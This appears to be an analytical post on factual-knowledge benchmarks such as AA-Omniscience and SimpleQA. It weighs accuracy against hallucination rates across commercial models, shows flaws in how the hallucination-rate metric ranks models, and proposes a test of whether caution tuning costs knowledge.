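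Which model is better depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer costs k. The two models are equally useful when

57 − 37k = 55 − 22k

which gives k = 2/15, or 0.13. GPT-5.5 is the better choice for a user who loses less than about an eighth as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, perhaps because they can check each answer in seconds. Everyone else should prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same calculation for Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon gives a threshold of about 0.54, so Fable's extra knowledge is worth its extra errors to more people.

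The same pattern appeared when the benchmark launched in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's high net scores to low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's mainly to accuracy. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%.

The hallucination rate is a poor basis for ranking models because a model raises its own rate when it gives a correct answer instead of declining. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right, so each correct answer shrinks the denominator. On v1.1, Fable 5.1 got 22 of 32 such questions wrong, a rate of 69%. If it had correctly answered one of the ten questions it declined, the rate would have been 22 out of 31, or 71%.

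This affects the company's overall Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Fable's answers on this benchmark contribute 6.80 + 1.56, or 8.36 points. With one more correct answer and one fewer abstention, they would contribute 6.90 + 1.45, or 8.35. The index would fall by 0.01 points because the model had given a correct answer, whereas a correct answer always raises the net score.

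### Knowing less or saying less

An article from DeepLearning.AI, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* (2026), concludes from these results that GPT-5.5 knows more than its peers but admits ignorance less often. The results support the second claim well, but not the first. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on about 71% of the questions it answered in full, and would have matched GPT-5.5's accuracy by getting 9% of the rest right. Gemini 3 Pro, which declined almost no questions, was only one point behind GPT-5.5. With 6,000 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points if we treat the two scores as separate samples.

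The break-even rate between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 is 25%. Carbon was right on about 93% of the questions it answered in full. It may well be able to answer as many questions correctly as Fable, or it may be able to answer far fewer and be good at declining those it would get wrong. Gemini 4 Argon is even more cautious, with the lowest hallucination rate on v1.1 (4%), but it is not among the top three for net score. Its accuracy therefore can't be much above 48%, and it must have declined or only partly answered about half the questions. The scores don't show how many of those it could have answered correctly.

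Even a clear difference in knowledge would be little evidence about the effect of tuning, because developers train on different text and most don't publish the sizes of their largest models. Artificial Analysis thought Grok 4's early lead in accuracy might be due to its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. In Li's data on open models, doubling the number of parameters added nearly 5 points to accuracy. Differences in size could easily produce or hide most of the gaps in accuracy between these models.

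Reasoning effort also affects scores, though less. At the top of the rankings, raising it one step typically adds about a point of accuracy. GPT-5.5 went from 56% to 57%, and Fable 5.1 from 67% to 68% on v1.1. The net score does not always improve with more effort. Astra scored 44 at its high setting and 43 at xhigh. These comparisons hold the model's weights fixed, so tuning did not cause the differences.

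Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions, which removes one source of variation. But some models will follow the instruction to admit ignorance more closely than others, so a different prompt might change the rankings. Developers usually report figures from their own prompts and settings. For o1-mini on SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues report 8.1%, while DeepSeek's table gives 7.0%. This 1.1-point difference is larger than the one between o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini at launch.

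Some entries may represent more than one model. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with "default fallback", and the older Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 fallback", which suggests that a second model answers some questions. Safety filters outside the model could also block a harmless question about medicine or chemistry. Artificial Analysis says such blocks can lower a score, but not materially.

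Published rankings also contain mistakes. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 28%, and Claude 4.1 Opus was third. A few months later, Artificial Analysis listed Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus at 0%. Neither model had been retrained, so the zeros are probably data errors.

### The closest pairs

Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of these differences. All of the pairs below became more cautious:

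| Earlier and later model | Test | Change in correct answers, in points | Change in wrong answers, in points | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini | SimpleQA | −0.5 | −27.1 | Reasoning before answering |
| GPT-4o, o1-preview | SimpleQA | +4.5 | −12.7 | Reasoning before answering |
| o4-mini, GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | −2 | −49 | A new generation of models |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | AA-Omniscience v1 | −1 | −18 | Unclear, probably the least |
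| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | AA-Omniscience v1 | +4 | about −20 | A new generation of models |

None of these pairs shows a large loss of correct answers. Astra's result looks the most impressive, and Artificial Analysis points out that its lower hallucination rate did not come with lower accuracy. But OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for Sol, so Astra may be a larger model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model's knowledge extends to April 2026. Better pretraining could have added more correct answers than extra caution removed.

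The Gemini pair is more informative. Judging by the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably an update of Gemini 3 Pro, with much of the same pretraining. If so, later training is the most likely reason that wrong answers fell from 40% of the questions to 22%. If Gemini 3 Pro had skipped 19% of the questions at random, its correct answers would have fallen by about 11 points and its wrong answers by only 8. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers fell by one point, which is within the range of chance, and its wrong answers fell by 18. By contrast, phi-4 chose which questions to decline only slightly better than chance.

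This is encouraging evidence that a developer can teach a large model to make far fewer errors without losing much accuracy, but weaker evidence that the model lost no facts. The totals would look the same if Gemini 3.1 Pro had stopped giving answers to 5% of the questions and learned the answers to another 4%.

Researchers outside Google could test this while Google still offers both models. Artificial Analysis published 600 questions from the original benchmark. They could ask both models these questions several times, then ask Gemini 3.1 Pro for its best guess wherever it had declined to answer a question that Gemini 3 Pro consistently got right. If 40 of the 600 questions changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the net change would be about one percentage point, small enough to detect a three-point loss. But the questions have been public since November 2025, so the newer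 model might have been trained on some of them.

Even this test would depend on a guess about what the two Gemini models share. Saved checkpoints of a single model are certain to have the same size and pretraining, so phi-4's base and final versions, the stages of OLMo 3, and the three Mistral models in Nakkiran and colleagues' calibration test are better evidence about tuning than any table of commercial models. However, all of them are much smaller than the models most people use.
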